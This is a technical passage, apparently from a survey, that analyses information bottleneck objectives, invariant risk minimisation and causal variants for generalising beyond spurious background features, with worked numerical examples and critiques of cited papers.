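The result extends beyond the training support largely because the classifier is linear. The entropy depends only on backgrounds that occurred in training, but a linear score with zero weight on B ignores every background, including a snowfield the classifier has never seen. A general network can reverse its answer on unseen backgrounds without any change in training entropy or error. Ahuja and colleagues suggest handling nonlinear mixtures by first recovering S and B from the input, but note that the available methods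 for doing this required strong assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

The penalty can also speed up learning when ERM would eventually find the right answer. On the two-bit example, gradient descent without a penalty approaches the classifier that uses only the shape, but the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight shrinks no faster than the reciprocal of the logarithm of training time. Ahuja and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that with a penalty on the variance of the score, a trainable substitute for its entropy, the time needed to bring the ratio below ε grows no faster than 1/ε. With a match rate of 90% and a penalty weight of 0.58, by the time the ratio falls below 0.001 with the penalty, it is still at least 0.09 under ERM. The result applies only to this example, trained by continuous-time gradient descent with an exponential loss.

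### A Gaussian case in which the penalty keeps the wrong feature

Another part of Theorem 4 covers linear regression with partially informative features. If the noise in the target is correlated with B in at least one training environment, both ERM and the bottleneck without IRM fail. IRM succeeds with or without the bottleneck, provided that there are more than twice as many environments as input dimensions and that the environments meet a mild condition on how they differ.

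Normal (Gaussian) variables show what goes wrong, because the bottleneck then has an exact solution. Let the background be an effect of the target, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example:

Y = S + noise, B = Y + noise,

where S and both noises are independent with variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both inputs is (S + B)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the best prediction from S alone. Together the inputs hold exactly one bit about the target. Separately, B holds 0.79 bits and S only 0.5.

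Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, proved that the optimal state for Gaussian variables is a linear projection of the input plus independent noise. When the target is a single number, the projection has the same direction as the best linear predictor at every value of β, and only the signal-to-noise ratio changes. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their critical value of 4/3 for this example corresponds to β = 0.75 here.

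For the example, their formula gives a state proportional to S + B, with a signal-to-noise variance ratio of 3/β − 4.

| β | Signal-to-noise ratio | Information about the input (bits) | Information about the target (bits) | Weight of S in the prediction | Weight of B in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Very large | Very large | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2.38 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
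| 0.3 | 6 | 1.40 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β reduces the prediction's sensitivity to the background and to the shape by the same factor. At β = 0.75 the state collapses to pure noise. A state that could use only S would collapse earlier, at β = 0.5, so heavy compression never favours the shape.

Suppose a new environment keeps the variance of the background but makes it independent of the shape and the target. The best predictor based on S alone still has an error of 1, but the unpenalised predictor (S + B)/2 has an error of 2, no better than always predicting the mean. If we switch off the encoder's noise at test time, shrinking both weights helps a little, with a lowest error of 1.75 at β = 0.6. With the noise left on, the error is never below 2.

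The failure comes from the dependence structure, not the Gaussian distribution. If the background were a noisy copy of the shape, B = S + noise, the same solution would put zero weight on B at every β. More generally, the exact optimum treats inputs with the same p(y|x) alike. In the example, the inputs (S = 1, B = 3) and (S = 3, B = 1) have the same p(y|x), so an optimal state cannot record which number came from the animal.

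With several targets, the optimal state can contain several directions. Chechik and colleagues show that these disappear one at a time as compression increases, each when β reaches its squared correlation with the matching combination of targets. The directions with the weakest correlations disappear first, so a causal direction with a weak training correlation is lost before a spurious direction with a strong one.

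### Labels that depend on two causes

In a PIIF example from Ahuja and colleagues, two independent fair bits, S₁ and S₂, cause the label. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ, and noise flips it with probability q in every environment. The background B is a copy of the label, flipped with a probability c that varies between environments but stays below q in training. The background therefore predicts the label more accurately in training than the causes do.

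They argue that the two causal bits have two bits of entropy and the background has one, so the bottleneck would exclude the causal bits. This argument holds only if the state must keep both raw bits. A nonlinear encoder can store their XOR in a single bit without losing information about the label. With q = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the candidates compare as follows.

| Learned state | Information kept about the input (bits) | Uncertainty left about the label (bits) | Objective at β = 0.1 |
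|---|---|---|---|
| Both causal bits | 2 | 0.811 | 1.011 |
| XOR of the causal bits | 1 | 0.811 | 0.911 |
| Background | 1 | 0.469 | 0.569 |
| XOR and background | 1.881 | 0.399 | 0.587 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |

The background still has a much lower objective than the XOR, because it predicts better and incurs the same penalty. Of the five states, the one with both the XOR and the background does best for β below about 0.08, the background alone does best from there to β = 0.53, and a constant state does best above that. The penalty makes matters worse here, because a moderate increase from small β removes the causal information and keeps the background.

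In another example, which combines both structures, the label is a noisy copy of one causal bit. One background bit is a noisy copy of that causal bit, and another is a noisy copy of the label. If the copy of the label is more reliable in some environments than in others, IRM excludes it but may keep the copy of the causal bit, which the bottleneck can remove.

### When the spurious feature has lower entropy

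Even in the FIIF case, a bottleneck can select the background if the background separates the classes perfectly in training. Deng and Jia (2022) construct two such examples in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Both use one-dimensional features and a label that is 1 when S is positive. The numbers below leave out label noise.

In their first example the dependence runs from the background to the causal feature, S = B + W, where W is noise.

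| Environment | Background B | Noise W | Causal feature S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −1 or 1 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| New | 1 | −2 or 2 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The sign of B predicts every training label, and so does the sign of S. Ahuja and colleagues' objective adds up the entropy of the state within each environment. A state equal to B is constant within each environment, so its entropy is zero, while a state equal to S has one bit of entropy in each. The bottleneck therefore selects B, which also satisfies IRM's invariance condition because the same rule is optimal in both training environments. In the new environment B is always positive, so the classifier always outputs 1 and is wrong half the time. Both values of S in the new environment occurred in training, so the support-overlap condition for the causal feature holds.

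In their second example, S takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability in every environment, and the label determines the background, B. B is −1 for class 0 and 1 for class 1 in one training environment, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other. A state equal to S has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, while a state equal to B has an entropy of one bit. The new environment swaps the backgrounds, with 1 for class 0 and −1 for class 1, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Every value of S and B in the new environment also appeared in training, but in different combinations.

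These examples do not contradict Theorem 4, which assumes B = AS + W. Under that assumption, the background is the causal feature plus extra noise, so it takes more bits to encode. In the first example, the extra noise is in the causal feature, so the causal feature takes more bits to encode than the background. Among linear scores that predict equally well, the penalty selects the one with the lowest entropy. The theorem's assumption that the noise is in the background guarantees that this score is the causal one.

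The strict preference for the background depends on the state being linear. A nonlinear encoder could store only the sign of S, which has the same entropy as the sign of B. Without label noise, the two states would then tie, as in the two-bit example with a match rate of 100%. A tie does not guarantee that training will choose the causal feature. With label noise, the background in the second example is strictly better even for a nonlinear encoder, because it copies the noisy label exactly.

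Deng and Jia generalize the examples in a theorem. It assumes that the causal features are bounded and strictly separable and satisfy support overlap. Under these assumptions, ERM, IRM and their bottleneck versions all fail if a hyperplane separates the training backgrounds of the two classes and the background has lower entropy than the causal features in every training environment.

They argue that such a hyperplane is likely to exist when the background has many dimensions, as in images. When the label determines the background, they expect one if the number of environments is less than half the number of background dimensions. This threshold fits cases like their second example, where each environment has a single background per class. Real backgrounds vary within an environment, and one photograph of a cow on sand may rule out separating the classes by the kind of ground. But with a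 thousand background dimensions and a few thousand photographs, some combination of background details may still separate them.

Deng and Jia also weaken the support-overlap condition. They require only that every linear classifier on the causal features that is optimal in training is also optimal in the new environment. If training values of S lie between −3 and −1 for one class and between 1 and 3 for the other, a new value of 5 violates support overlap but satisfies the weaker condition, because every optimal threshold from training puts 5 in the right class. The guarantee for their own method uses this condition. The method asks a person to label altered inputs, which provides evidence that the training distribution lacks.

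### Whether the bottleneck suffices on its own

Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, contrast their work with Ahuja and colleagues' combination of the bottleneck and IRM, and suggest that "IB alone enables the learning of invariant causal representation". The disagreement comes mainly from how they describe the data:

`environment → X ← content → Y`

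Alesiani and colleagues assume that the content, such as the cow, is independent of the environment, such as grass or desert. Their causal diagram has the same form as the one for a nuisance, with the environment independent of the target. Achille and Soatto's result therefore applies, and Alesiani and colleagues cite it in support. Ahuja and colleagues instead allow the background to depend on the shape or the label. If cows stand on grass more often than camels do, the grass depends on the content, and the diagram omits the dependence that leads a predictor to rely on the grass.

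Their derivation also relies on a loose bound. They want the state to have the same distribution in every environment, but they replace the divergence between these distributions with the average divergence between the states of pairs of inputs, one from each environment. They treat the two quantities as approximately equal, although the second is only an upper bound on the first. For example, if the state copies the label and two environments have equal numbers of cows and camels, the state has the same distribution in both, so the first quantity is zero. The second is infinite because some pairs contain a cow and a camel.

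They then show that this average divergence is also an upper bound on a form of mutual information between the input and the state. A bottleneck lowers the mutual information, but the divergence can stay high because it only bounds the mutual information from above. This step also assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, which excludes any change in how often cows appear on grass.

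Alesiani and colleagues' own test on coloured digits does not fit the diagram either. They generate each digit's colour from its noisy label, which makes the data PIIF, and reverse the relation between colour and label in the test set. After training on two environments in sequence, their method classifies 55% of test images correctly and ERM 24%. A predictor that used only the digit would get 75%, and random guessing would get 50%. The method evidently relies less on colour than ERM does, but 55% is weak evidence that it has learned to use the digit. The method also uses more than the penalty. It trains the network on the first environment, freezes it, and then uses the second environment to adjust a mask that removes features, so it has some of the information about environments that a bottleneck on pooled data lacks.

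## Objectives that add causal assumptions to the penalty

The bottleneck objective does not distinguish a cause from a background that predicts equally well, so several groups have added causal knowledge to it. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes many causal methods as penalising any change, from one environment to another, in a chosen statistic of selected coordinates of the state. The methods differ mainly in how they select the coordinates. For example, if someone has intervened on a known variable and the causal graph is available, the penalty applies to the coordinates that are not downstream of the intervention.

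### Environment labels

Ahuja and colleagues combine the bottleneck with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) under the name IB-IRM. They consider the states that keep the average error below a threshold and on which one predictor is optimal in every training environment. Among these they choose the state with the lowest entropy. For training, they turn the three requirements into three terms and add them up over the environments e:

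Rₑ(f) + λ (∂Rₑ(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² + γ Var(f).

Here f is the network's output score, Rₑ(f) is its average loss in environment e, and λ and γ are weights. The second term is nonzero when multiplying the score by a factor slightly different from 1 would lower the loss in that environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, this term is zero in both environments for a score equal to the cause X₁, but a nonzero score proportional to the effect X₂ can make it zero in at most one of them.

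The third term uses variance because entropy is hard to optimise. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a low variance guarantees a low entropy. The reverse does not hold, because a score that is −10 or 10 with equal probability has one bit of entropy but a variance of 100. The variance term therefore also penalises confident scores.

Ahuja and colleagues' example with both kinds of background bit needs all three terms. Suppose, for example, that the label copies the shape S but has a 25% chance of being flipped. One background bit, B₁, depends on the shape and matches it 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second. Another, B₂, is an effect of the label and matches it at the same rates. Entropy and uncertainty are averages over the two environments.

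| Learned state | Uncertainty left about the label (bits) | Best predicted probabilities the same in both environments | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.811 | Yes | 1 |
| S and B₁ | 0.811 | Yes | 1.595 |
| B₂ | 0.595 | No | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | Yes | 0 |

Without the loss term, the constant state would be optimal. Without the invariance term, B₂ would be optimal, because it predicts better than S at the same entropy. Without the entropy term, S and B₁ together would score the same as S alone.

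The invariance condition excludes B₂ only if the loss depends on predicted probabilities. With cross-entropy, B₂ violates the condition because the best predicted probability is 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. If the loss only counted errors, "copy B₂" would be the best rule in both environments, so the condition would not exclude B₂.

Theorem 4 covers IB-IRM for both linear classification with fully informative features (FIIF) and linear regression with partially informative features (PIIF), so Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which case applies. The theorem concerns exact solutions of the constrained problem, which the trainable loss only approximates. For regression, the error threshold can be anywhere between the noise variance and the target's variance, but the theorem would require at least 1,569 environments for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.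 The classification guarantee does not cover Deng and Jia's counterexamples.

#### Invariance as conditional information

IRM's derivative term is hard to optimise with nonlinear predictors. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, replace it with a mutual information. With E as the environment label, and in the notation used here, they

minimise H(Y|Z) + λ I(Y;E|Z) + β I(Z;X).

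The middle term equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,E), which is how much the environment label E would improve a prediction of Y made from the state Z. The method estimates this term by training one predictor on the state alone and another on both the state and the environment label, and measuring the gap between their losses. It trains the encoder to close that gap. If the second predictor is poorly trained, the method underestimates the gap.

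Older methods penalise I(Z;E) instead, so that the state has the same distribution in every environment. This goes wrong when the label proportions differ between environments. If cows make up 30% of the photographs in one environment and 70% in another, a state that copies the label carries 0.12 bits of information about the environment, so the method penalises it even though it is the right state. The conditional term is zero for this state.

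However, the weight λ may have to be large. In the example above, B₂ leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label when the environments are pooled, and S leaves 0.811. The invariance term for B₂ is only 0.014 bits, because match rates of 90% and 80% are similar. S therefore scores better than B₂ only if λ exceeds about 14.

Li and colleagues prove one formal result, that if I(Y;E|Z) = 0, the average label for a given state is the same in every environment. This follows from the definition of conditional independence. The result does not guarantee that the state contains only causes, or that the relation between state and label will hold in an environment absent from training. Li and colleagues add the bottleneck term to deal with two known failures of IRM.

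The first is a pseudo-invariant feature, a combination of spurious features that is stable across the training environments by chance. Suppose two background measurements average 1 and 3 for cows in the first environment, 3 and 1 in the second, and zero for camels in both. Each measurement's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 for cows and zero for camels in both. A third environment could break this pattern. Li and colleagues explain that in the linear case, each additional environment can expose about one spurious feature, so some remain when the spurious features outnumber the environments.

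The second, geometric skew, can occur even when the shape determines the label. Suppose a linear classifier must score every training cow at least 1 and every training camel at most −1. Most cows stand on grass, and their lowest shape reading is 0.1. The few cows on sand all have readings of at least 0.5. The camels follow the same pattern with the backgrounds swapped and the shape readings negative. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 10. If grass counts as 1 and sand as −1, weights of 3.33 on shape and 0.67 on background also satisfy every example, and training that favours small weights produces these weights instead. A cow on sand with a shape reading of 0.1 then scores −0.33, and the classifier labels it a camel.

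Li and colleagues argue that the bottleneck removes both kinds of feature because dropping a feature can never increase I(Z;X). But dropping the causal feature lowers I(Z;X) too. Their example limits the classifier to one feature and assumes that neither the pseudo-invariant feature nor the skewed one predicts as well as the invariant one. This assumption is reasonable for geometric skew in the FIIF case, where the background adds no information about the label, but doubtful for pseudo-invariant features. If the two measurements above have independent noise of variance 1, their sum identifies the animal about 92% of the time. With a noisy label that the shape predicts only 75% of the time, the bottleneck would probably keep the sum.

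Environment labels can also help without target labels. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) describes an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a compressed internal representation. It has one encoder shared by all environments and a separate encoder for each. The shared encoder is meant to capture what stays the same across environments. Because training doesn't use a target, the shared encoder can also capture invariant details that are useless for the eventual prediction.

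### Labels for altered inputs

In Deng and Jia's counterexamples, adding more environments would not have helped if the background still separated the classes in each one. Their method, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), instead changes an input and checks whether the label changes. It applies to linear classifiers and proceeds as follows.

1. Among linear states whose training error is at most the label-noise rate, find the one with the lowest entropy.
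2. Use a singular value decomposition to split the input into the directions that this state uses and the directions that it ignores.
3. Take one training example and make two copies. Set the used directions to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave the ignored directions unchanged.
4. Obtain a label for each copy. If the labels differ, keep the classifier and stop. If they agree, delete the used directions from all inputs and return to step 1.

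From the second round on, the algorithm puts the deleted directions back before it requests labels, so that the labeller receives a complete input.

In Deng and Jia's second counterexample, the bottleneck selects the background in the first round. For an example with S = 3, the label stays at 1 whether the background is set to a large negative or a large positive value, so the algorithm deletes the background. In the second round, the bottleneck selects S, the two copies of the example receive labels 0 and 1, and the algorithm stops. The procedure uses four extra labels in total.

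Deng and Jia prove that CSIB succeeds under all three kinds of dependence between S and B that they consider, even with data from one environment. The causal features must be bounded and strictly separable, and they must meet Deng and Jia's weaker version of support overlap. When the causal feature depends on the background, the background must also separate the training classes.

The test in step 4 depends on accurate labels. Suppose the labeller flips each answer independently with probability 0.25, the noise rate in many coloured-digit tests. Two inputs of the same class would then receive different labels 37.5% of the time, and the algorithm would stop with the background still in use. The test also fails if the first step returns a mixture such as S + B. Moving along that direction changes S as well as B, so the labels differ and the algorithm keeps both. The guarantee therefore relies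 on an exact solution in step 1. In practice, Deng and Jia minimise variance instead of entropy, and they attribute their method's occasional failures to this.

They expect a person to supply the labels. This is plausible when the altered input is still recognizable, such as a cow pasted onto sand, but an extreme shift along some direction in pixel space may produce an image that nobody can label. In some scientific applications, an experimenter or a simulator could supply the label by setting a variable and observing the outcome. For images, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a related method, in which a teacher gives feedback on counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that change the classifier's answer. The paper reports better results than other correction methods on five datasets, without prior knowledge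 of the confounders. It also introduces a set of tissue images with masks that show the causal and the spurious features. With such masks, a program could probably answer some of the questions that would otherwise need a pathologist.

### Effects of interventions

Simoes and colleagues change the target term of the bottleneck and leave the compression term alone. Their causal information bottleneck measures how much control the state gives over the target:

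minimise I(Z;X) − β I_c(Y|do(Z)).

The notation do(Z) means setting the state Z rather than observing it. Setting Z to z means setting the input to a value chosen at random, with each value weighted by how likely the encoder is to map it to z. The causal information I_c(Y|do(Z)) is how much setting Z reduces uncertainty about Y. As in Tishby and colleagues' version, β multiplies the target term.

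A simplified version of their mouse example shows the difference. Half the mice belong to a heavy strain and half to a light one. Half the mice in each strain carry mutation A. Mutation B does not affect body mass, but 90% of the heavy strain and 10% of the light strain carry it. Whether a mouse is heavy or light depends on mutation A in a quarter of cases and on its strain in the rest.

| Learned state | Information about mass when observed (bits) | Information about mass under intervention (bits) |
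|---|---|---|
| A | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| B | 0.278 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.353 | 0.046 |

If only one mutation fits into the state, the ordinary bottleneck keeps B. The causal version never does, because storing B takes one bit and gives no control over mass.

To calculate the last column without breeding experiments, Simoes and colleagues adjust for the strain. Among carriers of B, 87.5% of the heavy strain and 12.5% of the light strain have a high mass. In the observed data, 90% of carriers belong to the heavy strain, so 80% of carriers have a high mass. The adjustment weights the strains by their share of the whole population instead, which is half each, and gives 50%. The same calculation for mice without B also gives 50%, so B has no effect. In general, with C as the strain,

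p(y|do(z)) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_x p(y|x,c) p*(x|z),

where p*(x|z) is the distribution of inputs used to set the state.

The method requires either the distributions that interventions would produce or a set of measured variables that satisfies the backdoor criterion, but not the whole causal graph. A set satisfies the criterion if none of its variables is an effect of the input and together they block every non-causal path between the input and the target. The data alone cannot show that a set satisfies the criterion. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) describes a drug trial in which healthier patients choose the treatment, and presents the causal bottleneck as the remedy for such hidden confounding. But it works only if the trial recorded patients' health, or if the graph allows some other way to calculate the effect.

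Every combination of input and confounder that the formula uses must occur in the data. One of Simoes and colleagues' test systems appears to break this rule. In the equations as printed, the input (0, 1) never occurs when the confounder takes its higher value, so the formula alone does not determine the effect of that input.

If the objective gives compression no weight and the state has as many values as there are distinct effects, the optimal state groups inputs exactly by their effect on the target. The search is not guaranteed to find this optimum, but in three simulated systems it found the intended state in 100%, 98% and 95% of runs. The last system simulated mice that could carry four mutations. The third mutation mattered only in mice with both of the first two, and the fourth had no effect. The ordinary bottleneck failed to recover the intended state when there was confounding.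 So far the method handles only discrete variables.

A variable that controls the target may not predict it stably. In the mouse example, mutation A alone predicts body mass correctly 62.5% of the time and B alone 80%, so the causal state predicts less accurately than B in the original population. A's relation to mass also changes between populations. If 90% of the mice in a new population are from the heavy strain, the share of A's carriers with a high mass rises from 62.5% to 92.5%. The causal bottleneck identifies which mutation a breeder should change to control mass, but a predictor built on it still needs an assumption about how populations differ.

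### The causal graph around the target

Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, considers a source domain with known target values and a second domain where they are all missing. To avoid confusion, "target" continues to mean the variable Y, and "new domain" means the place where it is missing. Javidian restricts the encoder to the Markov blanket of Y, written M, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, Y is independent of all remaining variables. The objective is the usual one with M as the input:

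minimise H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;M).

The restriction does not worsen the exact optimum. If an encoder also uses the remaining variables N, replacing their actual values with a fresh random draw from p(n|m) leaves the relation between Z and Y unchanged, because N adds nothing about Y once M is known. The replacement also cannot increase the information Z carries about the input. By the same argument, using N cannot improve the exact bottleneck objective even without the restriction. The restriction helps when data are limited or when N takes values outside the training support, because a variable that the encoder never receives cannot change the prediction.

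For a single numerical target, the linear version projects the blanket onto one direction and then fits a least-squares predictor. If the projection is calculated correctly, this gives the same predictions as ordinary linear regression on the blanket, so the benefit comes from the choice of inputs, not the penalty. Javidian shows that the predictor's expected excess error shrinks in proportion to p/n, where p is the number of blanket variables and n is the number of source examples.

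#### Where the transfer guarantee stops

The central assumption is that p(Y|M) is the same in both domains. But the blanket includes effects of Y, which are the spurious features in the PIIF case. For S → Y → B, the blanket contains both S and B, and the method gives the same answer as the ordinary bottleneck. If the new domain breaks the link from Y to B, p(Y|M) changes and the guarantee no longer applies. A change in the noise of Y alone can also change p(Y|M), as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. Javidian suggests using only the direct causes when effects are unstable.

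Even when the assumption holds, the excess error carries over unchanged to the new domain only if the blanket variables have the same distribution in both domains. Javidian first states the result without this condition, then adds it in a later corollary. If the distributions differ, the excess error can grow by a factor of up to the largest ratio of the new density to the old one. That ratio is infinite for a Gaussian variable whose variance increases, and Javidian's gene-network test increases the variance of three such variables. If any of them belongs to the blanket, the bound is uninformative.

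The recommended way to check the assumption is to compare prediction errors between the two domains. But this requires some target values from the new domain, which are unavailable in this setting.

#### Experiments

Javidian's opening experiment has a few causes, many proxies that follow the causes and reverse sign in the new domain, and some irrelevant variables. In that domain, the blanket version has a root-mean-square error of 1.02, while the version with all variables has an error of 10.03. Javidian's explanation is that the unrestricted bottleneck favors the dominant proxies. But by the paper's theorem, the unrestricted linear solution gives the proxies no weight, so the large error must come from limited data or the implementation. The listed algorithm omits a step in the main derivation that converts the solution back to the original variables, which may be one cause. Without this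 step, the proxies get weight even with unlimited data. Something else probably went wrong too, because a predictor that relied on the proxies alone would have an error of only about 4.5 after the reversal.

In a simulated seven-variable system, the linear version also did best when Javidian changed the distribution of the target's noise. The guarantee does not cover that test, because the change alters p(Y|M). Doubling the input range relative to the source produced large errors in both the linear and neural versions, whether or not values were missing.

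The gene-network test uses 64 simulated variables. The linear version explained 57% of the variance of the missing trait and the neural version 12%, about the same as a method modelled on Li and colleagues' objective. An ordinary neural network did worse than always predicting the mean.

The most realistic test uses measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells. Javidian trained on 853 cells that had received one stimulation and predicted ten proteins in 913 cells that had received another. The linear version explained the most variance, or tied for the most, on eight of the ten. On five proteins its results were almost identical to those of a Bayesian network, a model of the dependencies among all the variables, as one would expect if both amount to the same linear regression. The neural version did best on one protein, but on another, PKA, its squared error was more than five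 times that of a constant prediction. For the protein Jnk, every method did worse than a constant prediction.

### Text and concept labels

Two further proposals use human descriptions. One of them, *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), guides the state with text rather than images. Its analysis assumes that the text is independent of the spurious component and that the state can hold only a fixed amount of information. Under these assumptions, spurious information from image guidance takes up room that invariant information could use, which raises a lower bound on the test error. The independence assumption is strong, because text that is just the class name holds as much information about the background as the label does.

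A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as horns or a hump, and computes the label from them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that such models have no mechanism to keep other information out of their concept representations. For each concept Cⱼ, represented by a part Zⱼ of the model's state, the paper adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information Zⱼ carries about the image X beyond the concept's value. The penalty requires concept labels for the training images, and it does not determine how the encoder recognises a concept. If every horned animal in training stood on grass, an encoder could infer horns from grass and incur no penalty.

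### Extra inputs compared

The five main methods need the following inputs beyond ordinary labelled training data.

| Method | Environment labels | Counterfactual labels | Causal graph | Data from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-IRM (Ahuja and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Invariant information bottleneck (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| CSIB (Deng and Jia) | No | Two per round, without label noise | No | No |
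| Causal information bottleneck (Simoes and colleagues) | No | No | Part: a measured backdoor set, unless the effects of interventions are known or can be calculated another way | No |
| Blanket-restricted bottleneck (Javidian) | No | No | Part: the target's Markov blanket | Inputs at prediction time; some target values to check the assumption |

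## How the penalty is approximated in neural networks

The proofs and worked examples so far use the exact value of I(Z;X). Neural networks for photographs or text are trained to minimise a substitute, which can fall even if the state Z keeps all its information about the background.

### Why the exact penalty is out of reach

I(Z;X) is the average of log p(z|x)/p(z) over inputs and states. The encoder gives the numerator, p(z|x). The denominator, p(z), is the average of p(z|x) over all possible inputs, which has no formula when the inputs are photographs or sentences. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) gives two exceptions, when all the variables are discrete and when they are jointly Gaussian.

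In a network without noise, the penalty I(Z;X) can be infinite. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that this happens for almost every choice of weights if the input has a continuous part and the activation function is, for example, tanh or leaky ReLU. With a single unit z = tanh(x), for instance, each further binary digit of z reveals roughly one more binary digit of x, and z has infinitely many digits, so it carries infinite information about x.

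For discrete inputs, such as text or a finite set of training images, I(Z;X) is finite, but without noise it changes only when inputs start or stop sharing a state. If each of 60,000 training images has its own state, I(Z;X) is log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, and a small change to the weights does not alter it. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize I(Z;X).

The exact penalty also does not depend on how the state arranges its information. Amjad and Geiger construct pairs of networks that have the same objective value, even though a simple threshold can read the label from only one network's output. Their remedies include adding noise to the state and replacing mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. They attribute the practical successes of bottleneck training to changes like these, not to the bottleneck principle itself.

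### The variational information bottleneck

In the variational information bottleneck (VIB), Alemi and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the state and replace both terms of the objective with upper bounds that a program can calculate.

The first bound concerns H(Y|Z). Let q(y|z) be the label probabilities that a second network, the decoder, computes from the state. Then

E[−log q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[D(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))].

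The left-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The divergence is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Y|Z).

The second bound concerns I(Z;X). Choose a reference distribution r(z) in advance, usually a standard normal distribution for each unit. Then

E[D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(Z;X) + D(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The left-hand side no longer contains the intractable p(z), and it is an upper bound on I(Z;X), so it can serve as the penalty. Adding β times this penalty to the cross-entropy gives a loss that is an upper bound on the exact objective. But training can reduce the penalty by making p(z) more like the reference distribution, without removing any information about the input from Z.

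#### The cost of one unit

Suppose the encoder gives a unit the mean μ and the noise variance σ² for a particular photograph. Its divergence from a standard normal distribution is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats,

and the costs of independent units add up. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average of μ² over photographs, divided by σ². For a given ratio, the cost is lowest when the average of μ² and the noise variance sum to 1, and it then equals ½ log₂(1 + ratio) bits.

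Now let the unit record the background, with one mean for grass and the opposite mean for sand, each in half of the photographs.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise variance | Penalty (bits) | Information kept about the background (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1/64 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 1/16 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the ratio from 63 to 15 cuts the penalty by a third but removes less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the background. Most of the penalty in the first row measures the mismatch between the unit's values, which form two narrow peaks, and the reference distribution, which is a single bell curve. A reference with two peaks in the right places would reduce the penalty to one bit in both the first and second rows.

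The bound still gives an upper limit on nuisance information. If a sufficient state has a penalty of 3 bits and the label accounts for one of them, Achille and Soatto's result limits the state's nuisance information to 2 bits. In practice this limit can be very loose. Alemi and colleagues got their best results on MNIST digits with a penalty of roughly 10 to 100 bits, although identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only 3.3 bits. The penalty does not show how much of the excess was information the state actually held about the images.

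#### One training step

Take a photograph of a cow, a state with one unit, and β = 0.01.

1. The encoder outputs a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. The program draws a random number from a standard normal distribution, say −0.4, and sets z = 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6.
3. The decoder multiplies z by its weight, say 1.4, and turns the result into a probability of 0.70 for "cow". The cross-entropy is −ln 0.70, or 0.36 nats.
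4. The penalty is ½(0.64 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.64 nats, which β reduces to 0.0064.
5. The program differentiates the sum and adjusts the weights of both networks. Since the random number does not depend on the weights, the gradient passes through z to the mean and the standard deviation.

The cross-entropy pushes the mean up, because a larger z makes "cow" more likely. The penalty pushes the mean towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1. For this photograph, the cross-entropy pushes the mean about fifty times as hard as the penalty does. If a unit records only the facing direction, the cross-entropy pushes its mean up for some photographs and down for others, so the weak but steady penalty can gradually turn the unit into noise. If a unit records the background, the cross-entropy consistently counteracts the penalty for as long as the background helps to predict the label.

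Alemi and colleagues used 256 such units on MNIST and reduced the test error from 1.38% to 1.13% with β = 0.001. The error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01. A second version with two units still predicted well at β = 0.1. For clean labels, the exact objective keeps the label information at any β below 1 in both networks, so a value of β tuned on one network is a poor guide to how much compression it would produce in another.

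#### Noise, optimisation and an exact alternative

The bound applies to the noisy state. At test time, some people average the predictions over several noise draws, and others pass on only the mean. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) evaluates its networks both ways. A background unit with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 adds only 0.007 bits to the penalty, but its mean alone identifies the background perfectly. This affects predictions only if the decoder, or a later predictor trained on the means, puts enough weight on that unit.

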